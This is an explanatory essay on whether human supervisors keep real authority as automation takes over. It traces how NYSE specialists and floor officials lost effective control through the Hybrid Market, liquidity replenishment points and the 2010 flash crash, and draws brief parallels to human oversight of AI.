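# Whether human supervisors keep real authority once automated systems match their performance: the record of stock and futures exchanges

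## How trading floors worked and what real authority means

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), a market for company shares in lower Manhattan, dates back to 1792. For most of its history, people traded face to face on its floor. In 1976 the exchange began automating this work in stages, starting with the delivery of orders and reaching the trades themselves about 25 years later. Other large stock exchanges went fully electronic, but the NYSE kept its floor. The Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020) reports that just before the COVID-19 pandemic, about 80 percent of trading was electronic and a few hundred floor brokers remained, down from about 2,000 a few decades earlier.

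The people who stayed kept certain powers over the machines, such as the power to slow trading in a stock, set its opening price or approve an exception to the rules. Each of these is a veto in the broad sense of a person's power to stop, change or reverse an automated system's decision. The record of what happened to those vetoes is unusually full because the exchange had to file its rule changes with its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The record has some bearing outside finance, because people who oversee AI systems hold powers of the same kind. How much a veto mattered depended on how the floor worked.

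### The floor and the people on it

In the early 1990s, computers already carried most orders to the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, but people still executed nearly all of them. *New York Stock Exchange Systems and Trading Procedures* (Hasbrouck, Sofianos and Sosebee, 1993) described four adjoining rooms with seventeen trading posts. Each stock traded at one spot at one post, where its specialist stood. The specialist was the exchange member who ran the auction in that stock and also traded in it with the firm's own money. The specialist's clerks worked at keyboards inside the post. Floor brokers, who handled orders for clients, walked from post to post, and those gathered at a post at any moment were called "the crowd". Brokerage firms took telephone calls from outside in booths along the walls.

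The specialist's job seems to have begun by accident. According to Mondo Visione, a publisher that covers exchanges, a broker with a broken leg sat down at the Western Union post in 1875, and colleagues in a hurry began leaving their orders with him.

The bid is the highest price someone will currently pay, the offer is the lowest price someone will currently accept, and the spread is the difference between them. A market order is an instruction to trade now at the best price available. A limit order sets the worst price the sender will accept and stays open until the market reaches that price. The specialist kept the order book, which consisted of the waiting limit orders.

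### One order from start to finish

Hasbrouck and colleagues give the example of a client who wants to buy 5,000 shares of a company, XYZ. The posted bid is $20 and the offer is $20¼, with plenty of shares available at both prices. The client's brokerage firm telephones its booth on the floor, and a clerk there pages the floor broker. The broker takes the details over one of the yellow telephones on the floor and walks to the XYZ post.

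The broker could pay the posted offer of $20¼ but instead calls out a bid of $20⅛ for 5,000 shares, and another broker in the crowd, who has shares to sell, accepts it. The buyer saves an eighth of a dollar a share, or $625, and the seller gets an eighth more per share than the posted bid of $20. An exchange employee marks the details on a card and feeds it into a reader, and the price goes out on the ticker. Later the two firms compare records, and shares and money change hands.

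If nobody in the crowd had answered, the specialist could match the order with a customer's order in the book, sell the shares from the firm's own inventory, or "stop" the order, which meant guaranteeing the posted price while looking for a better one. Hasbrouck and colleagues report that in 1992 specialists stopped 26 percent of the market orders that reached them electronically after the opening, and that 62 percent of the stopped orders then got a better price. So human handling made a measurable difference to many ordinary trades.

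By then, about 75 percent of orders came through the exchange's electronic delivery system and appeared on the specialist's screen, the Display Book. Most of these orders were small, and together they made up only 28 percent of the shares traded. Brokers still carried the large and awkward orders to the specialist's post themselves.

If two members could not settle a disagreement about a bid or an offer, a floor official settled it. Floor officials also supervised unusual situations and approved certain actions. Most were working members of the floor who served as volunteers. According to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021), the exchange's board appointed them each year, and they had to complete a course and pass an examination. In 1993 a specialist needed a floor official's approval to delay a stock's opening, to halt trading in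 it, or to trade at a price far from the last one, which meant one dollar for a stock under $20 and two dollars for any other. In 2021 the SEC approved a change that gave these duties to exchange employees called trading officials.

### The duty to keep a fair and orderly market

On a normal day the NYSE opened with an auction, which collects orders and trades them all at one price. It then ran a continuous market, in which a trade could happen whenever a buyer and a seller agreed. Keith and Grody write in *Electronic Automation at the New York Stock Exchange* that most professionals regard a single-price auction as the fairest way to set a price. The exchange also used continuous trading because people who want to trade at 11:14 do not want to wait for the next auction.

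In either kind of trading, orders can pile up on one side. If customers want to sell 1,500 shares at the going price and others want to buy only 1,000, there is an order imbalance of 500 shares, and somebody has to buy them or the price has to move. The specialist's main duty in this situation was to keep a "fair and orderly" market as far as practicable. Mondo Visione describes a market as fair if it is free of manipulation and no participant has an undue advantage, and as orderly if it works reliably and prices don't jump unreasonably from one sale to the next.

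The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (2005) describes the duty as an affirmative obligation to trade with the firm's own money when supply and demand were out of balance, and a negative obligation not to do so when customers' orders could be matched with each other. The negative obligation existed because specialists were tempted to profit by trading between customers. In the XYZ example, a specialist holding both orders could have bought from the seller at $20, sold to the buyer at $20¼ and kept $1,250 that belonged to the two customers.

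In 2008 the NYSE replaced the specialist with the designated market maker (DMM), who must quote prices and run the opening and closing auctions in assigned stocks. The exchange explained in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange, LLC; Notice of Filing* (2008) that its computers had taken over the matching of electronic orders, so the DMM would no longer act as agent for every order. The DMM still had to help keep the market orderly (the affirmative obligation), but no longer had to limit trades for its own account to those needed for that purpose (the negative obligation).

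### How the machines arrived

The main steps before that change, as Hasbrouck and colleagues and Hendershott and Moulton (2007), in *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*, give them, were these:

| Date | What the computers took on | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| March 1976 | DOT (Designated Order Turnaround) delivers small orders to the specialist's post | Specialists execute the orders |
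| November 1984 | SuperDOT absorbs DOT and related systems and accepts much larger orders | Specialists execute nearly all of them |
| December 2000 | Automatic execution of limit orders up to 1,099 shares, if the sender asks for it | Specialists execute the rest |
| 2003 | Automatic updating of the posted bid and offer | Specialists no longer refresh quotes by hand |
| October 2006 to January 2007 | The Hybrid Market makes automatic execution the default, for orders up to one million shares | Specialists run the opening and closing auctions, and trade by hand when prices move too fast |

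For the first twenty-four years, the computers mostly carried orders and people decided what to do with them. Once they began to execute trades and post quotes, the floor's share of trading fell quickly. Hendershott and Moulton found that floor participants accounted for more than half of NYSE trading volume at the start of 1999 and less than a tenth by the middle of 2007.

Automation started slowly largely because of who worked on the floor. Keith and Grody point out that automation elsewhere usually affected production workers or payroll departments, who had little power, but here it affected independent businesspeople, some of whom might sit on the exchange's board. An ambitious plan of the early 1970s, CENTAUR, would have had brokers carry terminals with batteries strapped to their belts. Floor members rejected it outright. When one brokerage firm changed its order forms to make keypunching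 quicker, its head broker tore up the new tickets in the middle of the floor and refused to trade until he got the old ones back. DOT succeeded because its cards looked like the tickets people already used, and because it was useful even if only some specialists adopted it. In those years the members almost had a veto over automation itself, which is more than any of them later had over a particular trade.

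### Five conditions for real authority

An exchange's rules may give a supervisor the power to halt a stock even if that person cannot make a difference in practice. Supervisors have real authority only if their decisions bind the whole system, they have enough time and information to decide, they are competent to judge, and they can refuse without penalty. A bad failure on one of these conditions can be enough to make a power ineffective, however well the others are met. The old trading floor met some of these conditions much better than others.

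A trading halt on the NYSE floor could stop the market in a stock or only stop trading at the NYSE, depending on the reason for the halt. With a floor official's approval, a specialist could halt a stock because of a large order imbalance, but buyers and sellers could still trade the same shares on regional exchanges that chose to stay open. If the halt was for company news, the regional exchanges generally stopped too.

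Specialists gradually lost the time to consider each order. In 1992 they took an average of 28 seconds to deal with an electronic market order, which was enough time to check the crowd for interest. They were supposed to expose every electronic order to the crowd, but this became impossible as orders multiplied, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of David A. Finnerty* (2009), a judge's decision on specialists' trading between 1999 and 2003. Clerks instead entered trades on their own within limits that the specialist had set. No rule had taken these decisions away from specialists, who simply had too many to make. Pastina and Labovitz (2017) say in *The Hybrid Market* that clerks made more than 45 million keystrokes on a typical day, and seven or eight a second in the more active stocks. Both are former NYSE executives, and Pastina helped design the system that replaced this work, so they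 have some interest in showing that the change was necessary. However, the judge's decision supports their account.

Few supervisors of any machine have had better information than the specialist. The Display Book faced the post, so the crowd could not see the electronic orders on it, and traders outside the building could not see the order book at all until the exchange began publishing it in January 2002. But the specialist also traded and could profit from this information, which is a reason not to assume that giving a supervisor more information is purely good.

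Competence came mostly from practice. According to the SEC judge, specialists usually started as backup clerks and then became front-line clerks, so they had typically spent years handling routine orders before they had to judge a difficult one. That kind of training depends on people having routine orders to handle.

The penalty for refusing can be informal. The exchange graded specialists on speed, and from April 1993 it would step in if a specialist firm failed, in two quarters out of four, to deal with 90 percent of its electronic market orders within 60 seconds. Holding an order longer than that to think about it counted against the firm. But the exchange stopped the clock when a specialist guaranteed the customer the posted price, so the specialist could then look for a better price without being marked as slow. A supervisor who is graded on throughput without such a provision will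 tend to learn to approve rather than refuse.

### Nominal authority and the trouble with override rates

These conditions describe the supervisor's situation, but results need a separate test. The simplest is to ask what would change if an automatic yes replaced the person. If outcomes would hardly differ, the authority is nominal. The NYSE similarly wrote in its 2021 filing with the SEC that floor officials' approval had in some cases become "pro forma rather than substantive".

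A fair comparison between a floor official and automatic approval has to include the official's effect on what brokers propose. If brokers avoid wild prices because they know the official would reject them, the official may never refuse anything and still make a large difference, since automatic approval would bring the wild prices back. The comparison also has to include rare cases, because one refusal in a year can justify the post if it prevents a disaster.

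We can learn very little about a supervisor's authority just by counting how often they override the machine. Suppose a supervisor reverses ten of 10,000 automated decisions. The override rate is 0.1 percent whether the machine made ten mistakes and the supervisor caught them all, or it made 500 and the supervisor missed 490.

The exchange's policing of its own specialists is a real case of this, with analysts reviewing the output of an automated alarm. The alarm looked for specialists who traded for themselves ahead of customers. Between 1999 and 2002 it produced close to 4,000 alerts, and the analysts referred about 200 of them, some 5 percent, for further investigation. Seen alone, that figure would fit an honest floor and an oversensitive alarm. The SEC found something else: unlawful trading at all seven specialist firms, which cost customers more than $158 million between 1999 and 2003.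 (The exchange settled without admitting or denying the findings.)

The alarm ignored any order that had been on the screen for less than 90 seconds, later reduced to 60. As early as 1992, specialists had been dealing with about nine in ten electronic market orders within a minute, so most such orders would have been gone before the alarm could apply to them. The analysts generally looked at one randomly chosen day a month for each firm, starting with no more than three alerts. In April 1999 one firm set off almost 200 alerts, more than 40 of them in a single stock, and the analysts referred none. The exchange's internal auditors had warned that the settings were too loose. These failures could be found only by checking the trades that the alarm had missed and the analysts had let through, not from the referral rate.

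## How automatic execution took trades out of the specialists' hands

Until late 2006, specialists on the New York Stock Exchange still executed most trades by hand. Since December 2000, customers had been able to use a service called Direct+ to request automatic execution, in which a computer matches an order without human involvement. But Direct+ handled only 11.4 percent of the exchange's volume in 2005, according to the SEC's order approving the Hybrid Market (*Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Order Approving Proposed Rule Change*, Federal Register, 2006). Within four months of its main launch in October 2006, the Hybrid Market made automatic execution the normal way to trade almost every stock on the exchange.

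### What the new rules changed

The exchange applied to the SEC in February 2004 and got its approval in March 2006, after several amendments and 43 comment letters. The main differences, as the SEC's order and Hendershott and Moulton describe them, were these:

| | Direct+ before the change | Hybrid Market |
|---|---|---|
| Largest order | 1,099 shares | One million shares |
| When execution is automatic | Only if the sender asks for it | By default, for any limit order that can trade at once |
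| Repeat orders | One every 30 seconds for each customer | No restriction |
| Prices an order can reach | Only the best posted price | Further prices in the order book, up to a set limit |
| How a specialist can switch it off | Post a quote for only 100 shares, or report floor trades by hand | Signal a large order imbalance, or report a very large trade by hand |

Under the old rules, a customer who wanted to buy 5,000 shares through automatic execution had to split the order into five and take at least two minutes to send them. Under the new rules, the customer could send a single order. George Rutherfurd, a consultant who wrote to the SEC ten times about the plan, objected to the way the system priced large orders. If sellers were offering 1,000 shares at $20.10, another 2,000 at $20.11 and 3,000 at $20.12, the computer would buy the first 1,000 at $20.10 and the other 4,000 at $20.12,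 including the 2,000 whose owners would have accepted $20.11. A floor broker might have bought those 2,000 shares at $20.11 and saved the customer $20.

Customers could still send an order to the floor in the hope of a better price. But if nobody improved on the posted price within 15 seconds, the computer executed the order, as long as automatic execution was available. In 1992 specialists had taken an average of 28 seconds to handle an electronic market order, nearly twice the new limit.

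The last row of the table matters most for the specialists' authority. Under the old rules, a specialist could disable automatic execution in a stock by posting a quote for 100 shares, which sent the orders to the specialist instead. This was a real veto, since the specialist could decide from one moment to the next whether trading in the stock would be automatic. The Hybrid Market left specialists with two narrow forms of this veto. They could post a deliberately wide quote to signal an imbalance of at least 10,000 shares or $200,000, but had to follow set procedures and consult floor officials. They could also suspend automatic execution while they reported a trade of about that size involving orders in the book. Otherwise, trading became manual mostly when a rule required it, for example at a liquidity replenishment point (LRP), a price limit that switched a stock to manual trading.

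Specialists had already lost control of the posted prices. Before 2003 they updated the exchange's best bid and offer by hand, so other traders learned of a better price only when the specialist posted it. In 2003 the exchange introduced Autoquote, software that updated the quote as soon as a customer's limit order improved it. The SEC already required specialists to display such orders immediately, and Autoquote helped them comply. The change seems to have taken little judgement away from specialists, because the rules had left them little to exercise, but they could no longer slow the market by posting quotes late.

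### Why the exchange gave up manual trading

Hendershott and Moulton report that the exchange gave three reasons: it expected trading volume to keep growing, it believed customers wanted a choice between speed and the chance of a better price, and new federal rules favoured fast markets.

Volume was the most practical reason for automatic execution. Clerks were already entering tens of millions of keystrokes a day, so an exchange that expected more orders would have needed either more clerks or less work per order.

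Customers wanted speed because a delay leaves them unsure what price they will get, or whether they will trade at all. Delay is especially harmful to someone buying one stock while selling another, or feeding a large order into the market in small pieces. The brokerage firm Ameritrade told the SEC that automatic execution should always be available because, it argued, customers most need certainty when news breaks or prices move fast. The exchange wanted people to step in at those same moments.

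The new federal rules were Regulation NMS (for "national market system"), which the SEC adopted in 2005. Its order protection rule stops one exchange from trading at a worse price than another exchange is displaying, but it protects only quotes that are open to automatic execution. Suppose the NYSE displays an offer to sell at $20.10 and a rival displays one at $20.12. The rival generally can't sell to a buyer at $20.12 if a computer can accept the NYSE's offer at once, but it can if a person on the floor has to accept it.

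Under the SEC's rule, whenever a specialist slowed a stock to manual trading, the exchange's quote in that stock lost its protection. The SEC noted in the Federal Register order that this might encourage the exchange to keep manual periods short and rare. Hendershott and Moulton go further and argue that the rule made traditional floor trading effectively impossible, because people are too slow. The rule can't be the whole explanation, since the exchange had filed its first plan more than a year before the SEC adopted it, but it strongly discouraged a return to manual trading.

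### Specialists' algorithms

A specialist working by hand could not compete with computers that traded in under a second, so the exchange let specialist firms trade through their own algorithms. The exchange's systems sent these algorithms a copy of each incoming order before other traders could see it, while the order itself went on to the Display Book for execution. The algorithms could respond by adding shares at the posted price, offering the customer a better price, matching a better price on another exchange, or trading with the posted quote. They could also post and withdraw quotes.

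The SEC's order attached conditions to this. The firm could offer a customer a better price only if it was already quoting at least 1,000 shares of the stock, or 500 if the stock was not among the 100 most active. The improvement had to be at least three cents if the spread was wider than five cents, with smaller minimums for narrower spreads. The exchange delayed any message that traded with the posted quote, so that the firm's early look at orders would not give it a speed advantage. Each message carried a code for its reason, and an outside auditor had to check every year that the algorithms followed the rules.

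The specialist on the floor could turn the algorithm on or off and adjust its settings. But once the algorithm had generated a message, nobody could stop, change or cancel it on its way to the Display Book. The specialist therefore decided in advance about a whole class of trades and could not veto a particular one. Turning the algorithm off only took the specialist's own firm out of the trading, and the exchange's computer still matched customers' orders with each other.

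Algorithmic trading fit awkwardly with the negative obligation, which let specialists trade for their own firms only when the market needed it. The SEC acknowledged that a specialist would no longer handle each trade and might not know what other orders were available before the firm's money was committed. Floor brokers could also now place hidden orders in the system, which the algorithm could not see. The SEC decided that a specialist could still meet the obligation by designing the algorithm to support a fair and orderly market, using all the information available to it, and by adjusting it as conditions changed. In practice, specialists now decided how the software should trade instead of deciding on each trade themselves.

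### The trading cases

Specialists could not easily argue that customers needed their discretion, because the SEC had found that specialists at all seven firms traded unlawfully for their own accounts, either ahead of customers' orders or between them.

In March 2004 the SEC (2004) and the exchange announced that five of the firms would pay $241.8 million, made up of $154.1 million in disgorgement (the surrender of improper gains) and $87.7 million in penalties. The other two firms settled later that year, bringing the total to $247 million. In April 2005 the SEC (2005) brought proceedings against 20 former specialists, alleging that they had traded ahead of customers "pervasively". Fifteen of them also faced criminal charges (Los Angeles Times, *15 Big Board Floor Traders Indicted on Fraud Charges*). The exchange agreed to spend $20 million on outside audits of its oversight and to test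 video and audio surveillance of floor trading in at least 20 stocks.

The exchange pointed out that specialist firms had made $155 million in illegal profits over five years, while it handled $50 trillion in trades, according to the Deseret News' *15 nyse specialists charged*. That is about 31 cents for every $100,000 traded, which is a fair measure of what the average customer lost. A loss that small is also very hard for a customer to notice, which is a reason to worry about discretion that only the specialist can observe.

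The abuse relied on the same powers that let an honest specialist do a good job. The specialist saw the orders on both sides, decided which would trade first, and could hold one back while looking for a better price. When a computer matches buyers with sellers by a fixed rule, the specialist can't step between them, whether to help customers or to take advantage of them.

It's less clear how much the scandal contributed to the Hybrid Market. The exchange filed its plan seven weeks before the first settlements, though newspapers had been writing about the investigation since the previous April. The coming federal rules and customers' complaints about speed might have been enough without the scandal. But distrust of specialists did affect the plan's details. The SEC justified limiting their power to switch off automatic execution by saying this would make automatic execution more widely available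 and ease concerns that specialists might manipulate the switch for their own benefit.

### Objections to looser duties

Few of the letters to the SEC defended human judgement as such. The Independent Broker Action Committee did, because it feared that the exchange would eventually phase out the floor auction and that investors would lose the better prices that came from dealing face to face. Most critics complained that specialists were keeping too many privileges in a market that needed them less. The fund company Vanguard and the Investment Company Institute, the funds' trade body, objected that the algorithms would see orders before investors did. Rutherfurd complained that specialists, who were once supposed to step in only when nobody else would trade, would now shut everyone else out.

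The sharpest dispute was over specialists sharing trades with customers. Floor brokers had been able to stop a specialist who was adding to the firm's own position from sharing a trade with their clients. The new rules removed that right for orders that brokers placed in the electronic system. Rutherfurd argued that if customers' orders could fill the whole trade, the specialist's participation was by definition unnecessary and so broke the negative obligation.

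The exchange replied that specialists already had the information the algorithms would receive, and that without algorithms they could not keep prices steady in a market where trades executed without waiting for them. It said specialists provided about 9 percent of volume and that about 80 percent of this trading was stabilising. It added that the negative obligation, which barred specialists from unnecessary trading for their own accounts, would still apply. The SEC accepted that the new features might make it harder for specialists to judge whether a trade was necessary, but found that the likely benefits to the market justified the risk.

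Later in 2006 the exchange also proposed that regulators stop testing whether each of a specialist's trades was necessary and instead look at the overall pattern, focusing on trading that caused excessive price movements. This would have been a weak safeguard against the kind of abuse the SEC had just punished. A specialist who steps between two customers to make a few cents doesn't move the price much, and can do it many times without producing an alarming pattern.

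The critics reasonably argued that automation could make the old duty easier to enforce, since a firm can program an algorithm not to trade when a customer's order could take its place. But the exchange had decided to hide some of the brokers' orders from the algorithm, so this would not have worked for those orders. On balance, the critics seem to have been right that the exchange was keeping the specialist's advantages while the reason for them disappeared.

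### What happened to trading

To measure the effect of the change, Hendershott and Moulton matched 500 NYSE stocks with 500 stocks of similar market value and share price on Nasdaq, an electronic market that did not change its rules at that time. They compared the 20 trading days before each NYSE stock switched with the 20 days after. The NYSE switched most of its stocks in December 2006, so without the Nasdaq stocks as a control, anything else that affected the market that month could have looked like an effect of the new rules.

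The floor's share of volume in these stocks fell from 15.3 percent to 11.2 percent. Specialists' share fell from 6.8 to 4.5 percent, and floor brokers' from 8.5 to 6.7 percent. The drop looks small for such a large reform because the figures count only trading in which floor members bought or sold, for themselves or for clients. When a specialist matched two electronic orders by hand, the trade counted as electronic. That is why the floor's share across the whole exchange was already down to just over 20 percent in June 2006, even though specialists had executed almost nine-tenths of volume by hand the year before. The figures don't measure the Hybrid Market's main effect, which was to remove specialists from other people's trades.

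Customers had started to leave the floor well before the rules changed. The floor's share began to fall noticeably around January 2002, when the exchange first let outsiders see the order book. People off the floor could then make many decisions that had previously required someone at the post.

Trading became much faster and slightly more expensive. Hendershott and Moulton's *Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (2011) reports that the time to execute a market order fell from 10 seconds to less than one, and that spreads widened. The paper's 2007 draft reports that in all but the smallest fifth of stocks, the cost of trading rose by about half a basis point (0.005%) relative to the Nasdaq stocks. That was almost a tenth of its earlier level, or roughly $5 for someone who bought $100,000 of shares and sold them again. The smallest stocks showed no clear change.

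The two versions differ on prices. The draft found larger price swings within five-minute periods and no change in how efficiently prices reflected information. The published version concludes that prices became less noisy and more efficient, and this later result is the one to rely on. When specialists stopped handling ordinary trades, customers paid a little more to trade at once but got speed and more accurate prices.

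The published study attributes the higher cost to adverse selection, the risk of trading with someone who knows more than you do. People on the floor had some protection against this because they dealt with each other every day. A broker who hid bad news from a specialist in the morning could expect worse treatment in the afternoon. In the draft, before the change, trades purely between floor members moved prices less than purely electronic trades did. Afterwards they moved prices more, which suggests that this cooperation broke down. However, these floor trades made up less than 2 percent of volume.

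The draft also attributes the higher costs to the decline of the floor. This is plausible but hard to establish, because the same reform made trading faster and let orders run through several prices at once. Either change could have raised costs even if just as many people had stayed on the floor. The sudden closure of the floor in 2020 gave researchers a cleaner test of what its people contributed.

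### From specialist to designated market maker

By January 2007 specialists had in practice lost nearly all their power to execute ordinary trades, and with it most of their job. The switch to designated market makers (DMMs) in 2008 made this official by ending the role of agent and the negative obligation. DMMs also gave up the early look at incoming orders, which had drawn many complaints. This arrangement was more coherent than the one of 2006 because DMMs had fewer special restrictions and fewer special advantages. Their job was now mainly to quote prices and run the auctions.

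Specialists lost the time to decide before they lost any of the other four conditions for real authority. At that point they still had full power under the rules, the best information in the market and years of practice. Clerks were already entering trades for them between 1999 and 2003, and the Hybrid Market then executed trades in less than a second, faster than any person could. Specialists next lost the freedom to refuse without penalty, because under Regulation NMS the exchange's quote lost its protection whenever a specialist insisted on trading by hand. Their information got worse only after that, when brokers began to hide orders in the electronic system, and by then they had little time to use it.

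## Returning control to a person when prices move fast

The Hybrid Market took ordinary trades away from specialists, but the New York Stock Exchange still wanted a person to take over when a price moved suddenly, so it used price limits called liquidity replenishment points (LRPs). Their hardest test came on May 6, 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within about 20 minutes.

### How an LRP worked

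Suppose a stock is trading at $40 and its lower LRP is $39.50. A large sell order arrives, and the computer matches it with one bid after another until the price reaches $39.50. Automatic execution then stops, although the exchange still displays a quote. The specialist (from 2008, the DMM) looks for more buyers and finds a price at which the waiting orders can trade, and then automatic execution resumes.

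In *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, Schapiro (2010), then the SEC's chairman, compared the LRP to a speed bump. She pointed out that it stopped trading even when more buyers were willing to trade just past the limit. In the example, someone bidding $39.45 would have to wait, and so would the seller who might have accepted that price.

When a price moved past limits set by the exchange, the computer handed control to the specialist, who decided the price at which trading would resume. The specialist's authority therefore depended on how tight the limits were. Just after the launch, the market was in automatic mode 98.9 percent of the time, which left an average of about four minutes of manual trading per stock in a six-and-a-half-hour day. Those minutes could still matter a great deal, because they came when the price was moving most. The exchange then loosened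 the limits, so people took over even less often.

### The crash of May 6, 2010

Share prices were already falling that day because of the Greek debt crisis. By 2:42 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down 3.9 percent. Schapiro told the Senate that it lost another 573 points in the next five minutes, leaving it 9.16 percent below the previous day's close, and then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. The rule for halting trading in all stocks required a fall of 10 percent, so it was not triggered.

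The flash crash of May 6, 2010, began in Chicago with the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, one firm used an algorithm with no price or time limit to sell 75,000 of these contracts between 2:32 and 2:51 p.m. Buyers' waiting orders fell from about 100,000 contracts that morning to about 1,000 by about 2:45 p.m.

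Stock traders then pulled back as well. Many told the investigators that they stopped or cut back their trading because they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data error, and carrying on seemed reckless. Pulling back was sensible for each firm, but together the firms' decisions removed the buyers that everyone else was relying on. Berman observed that nobody spent the roughly $25 million needed to buy the Procter & Gamble shares on sale at a 23 percent discount, and the stock fell another 13 percentage points before it recovered.

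The falling prices set off many LRPs on the NYSE. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, gives a count. The morning had looked like an average day that year, but between 2:00 and 2:30 p.m. more than 200 securities hit an LRP, and in the next half-hour about 1,000 did, nearly a third of all those listed on the exchange. The count excludes LRPs that lasted a second or less, which would have been too short for a person to act.

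Numbers like these are a problem for any arrangement that calls in a person when something unusual happens, because unusual cases that arrive one at a time on a quiet day arrive together in a crash. The people on the floor had to find prices for hundreds of stocks at once while the traders they would normally have asked to buy were leaving the market.

### Accenture at one cent

Shares of the consulting company Accenture had traded at around $40. According to *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) by CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, the stock hit a liquidity replenishment point (LRP) at 2:46:10 p.m. Trading continued on other exchanges. CFTC and SEC staff found that the best bid anywhere was still about $30 at 2:47:47 but had dropped to one cent seven seconds later. Shares traded at that price until 2:48:01, and within seconds the stock had recovered all of its value.

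Accenture shares could trade at one cent because of stub quotes. Some market makers had to quote prices for both buying and selling at all times, and those who did not want to buy posted bids so low that they expected nobody to accept them. Once the serious bids for Accenture were gone, these stub quotes were the best bids left, so computers matched market orders to sell with them. Exchanges later cancelled these trades and others at extreme prices. More than 7,000 of the cancelled trades were at five cents or less.

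While a stock was in slow mode, other venues could ignore the NYSE's quote. A broker's computer with shares to sell could send the order to the NYSE and wait for a person to handle it, or send it to another exchange and trade at once. The other exchange might have far fewer buyers, so the same order could push the price down further. CME Group argues that this happened to Accenture and Procter & Gamble. Procter & Gamble hit its LRP at 2:45:52 and reached its low for the day, down 36 percent, 83 seconds later.

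These times show that an LRP could not protect a stock's price across the market, but not that the LRP caused the fall. CME Group gives only the time when each LRP took effect, and Schapiro said that a stock in continual decline could return to automatic trading and slow again almost immediately. CME Group also had an interest in drawing attention away from its own market, where the crash had started. Its third example, 3M, counts against its argument, because by CME Group's own times the stock hit its low almost five minutes before its LRP took effect.

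### Whether the LRPs made the crash worse

In May 2010 the CFTC and SEC staff left this question open. Some people had told them that LRPs reduced the number of buyers in the market as orders went elsewhere, and others that the pauses attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling. By October Berman could report that, in interviews, the traders who had withdrawn said LRPs did not disrupt their routing of orders or prevent them from trading. They had noticed the unusual number of LRPs but took it as a sign of how volatile the market was.

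The staff's figures on cancelled trades also suggest that LRPs had little effect in either direction. The exchanges cancelled trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 price, so a cancelled trade is a good sign that a security's price had collapsed somewhere:

| Where the security was listed | Securities | Securities with cancelled trades | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
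| NYSE (had LRPs) | 3,277 | 56 | 1.7% |
| Nasdaq (no LRPs) | 2,946 | 42 | 1.4% |
| NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange (mostly funds) | 1,088 | 225 | 20.7% |

NYSE and Nasdaq stocks did about equally badly in the collapse, which suggests that LRPs neither were a major cause of it nor protected stocks well. The comparison is rough because the companies on the two exchanges differ in size and type, but the result fits what traders told the investigators. About 83 percent of the securities with cancelled trades did not trade on the NYSE, so LRPs could not have affected them directly.

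The NYSE handled about one in seven of all trades in those 20 minutes, but none of the 20,761 cancelled trades took place there. The staff thought LRPs were the likely reason. Investors whose orders stayed on the NYSE were therefore protected from the absurd prices. But the prices of 56 NYSE-listed securities still collapsed on other venues, and the pause did nothing for investors whose brokers had sent their orders there.

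Lee, Cheng and Koh argue in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash"?* that LRPs may have driven buyers away when the market most needed them, and that pauses starting at different times in different markets may have made the crash worse. In their earlier simulations of trading between computer agents, changing the rules in the middle of trading tended to do more harm than good, because the agents had to adjust to the new rules and then back again. This is a reasonable warning about any sudden switch between automatic and manual control, but it is a weaker explanation of May 6 than the interviews provide, because the investigators spoke to the traders who had withdrawn.

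### Five seconds in the futures market

The E-mini had an automatic pause of its own, which CME called stop logic. Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which tell a computer to sell if the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next, and so on. Before executing a batch of these orders, CME's system checked whether they would move the price outside a set range, which was six index points in either direction for the E-mini. If so, it stopped all trading in the contract for a few seconds, though traders could still enter, change or cancel orders.

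On May 6 the pause began at 2:45:28 p.m. and lasted five seconds. The E-mini had just reached its lowest price of the day, and it rose when trading resumed. CME Group argues that the pause gave buyers time to return. The timing supports this, but it is only one case, and a pause that starts after a steep fall will sometimes coincide with the bottom by chance.

Nobody at CME had to judge anything during those five seconds, which would hardly have given a person time to understand the situation. An LRP was meant to give a specialist or DMM time to find a price, whereas stop logic gave time to all traders, including algorithmic ones.

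The other difference was coverage. The E-mini traded on only one market, so when CME stopped it, nobody could buy or sell the contract. Traders could still sell the shares in the index, or a fund that tracked it. But for the half-hour around the crash, trading in the E-mini was about four to eight times as large as trading in SPY, the main fund tracking the same index, and the E-mini's price tended to move first. A pause seems able to work without covering every trade, as long as it covers the market where most of the price is being set.

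The NYSE had once been that place for its own stocks. Schapiro noted that investigators of the 1987 crash could concentrate on trades made largely on one or two markets. Other exchanges could ignore a pause on the NYSE floor even then, but they had too little business for this to matter much. By 2010 trading had spread across many venues, and slowing a stock on the NYSE had much less effect on the market as a whole. The floor's authority had shrunk because trading moved elsewhere, without any rule taking it away, so the exchange's rulebook would not have shown the change.

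Competition also makes a partial pause hard for one exchange to fix alone. If the NYSE had tightened its limits to give people more control, it would have lost more orders to faster rivals, and loosening them to keep those orders would have reduced that control. WatersTechnology's *Industry Seeks Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* reports that the exchange's operators suggested pauses that would apply across the whole market.

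### Pauses that bind every venue

Berman compared the uncoordinated pauses of May 6 to a stadium. Everyone can see the field if the whole crowd sits or the whole crowd stands, but not if half of it does each. Within two weeks of the crash the exchanges had proposed a common pause for individual stocks, and later rules went further:

| Rule | What sets it off | What happens on every venue |
|---|---|---|
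| Single-stock circuit breaker (2010) | The price moves 10 percent or more within five minutes | Trading in the stock stops for five minutes |
| Limit up/limit down (from 2013) | The best offer falls to a lower price band, or the best bid rises to an upper one | No trade can take place outside the bands; if the orders at the band do not clear within 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes |
| Market-wide circuit breaker (current levels from 2013) | The S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 percent below the previous close | All stocks stop, for 15 minutes at the first two levels (only before 3:25 p.m.) and for the rest of the day at the third |

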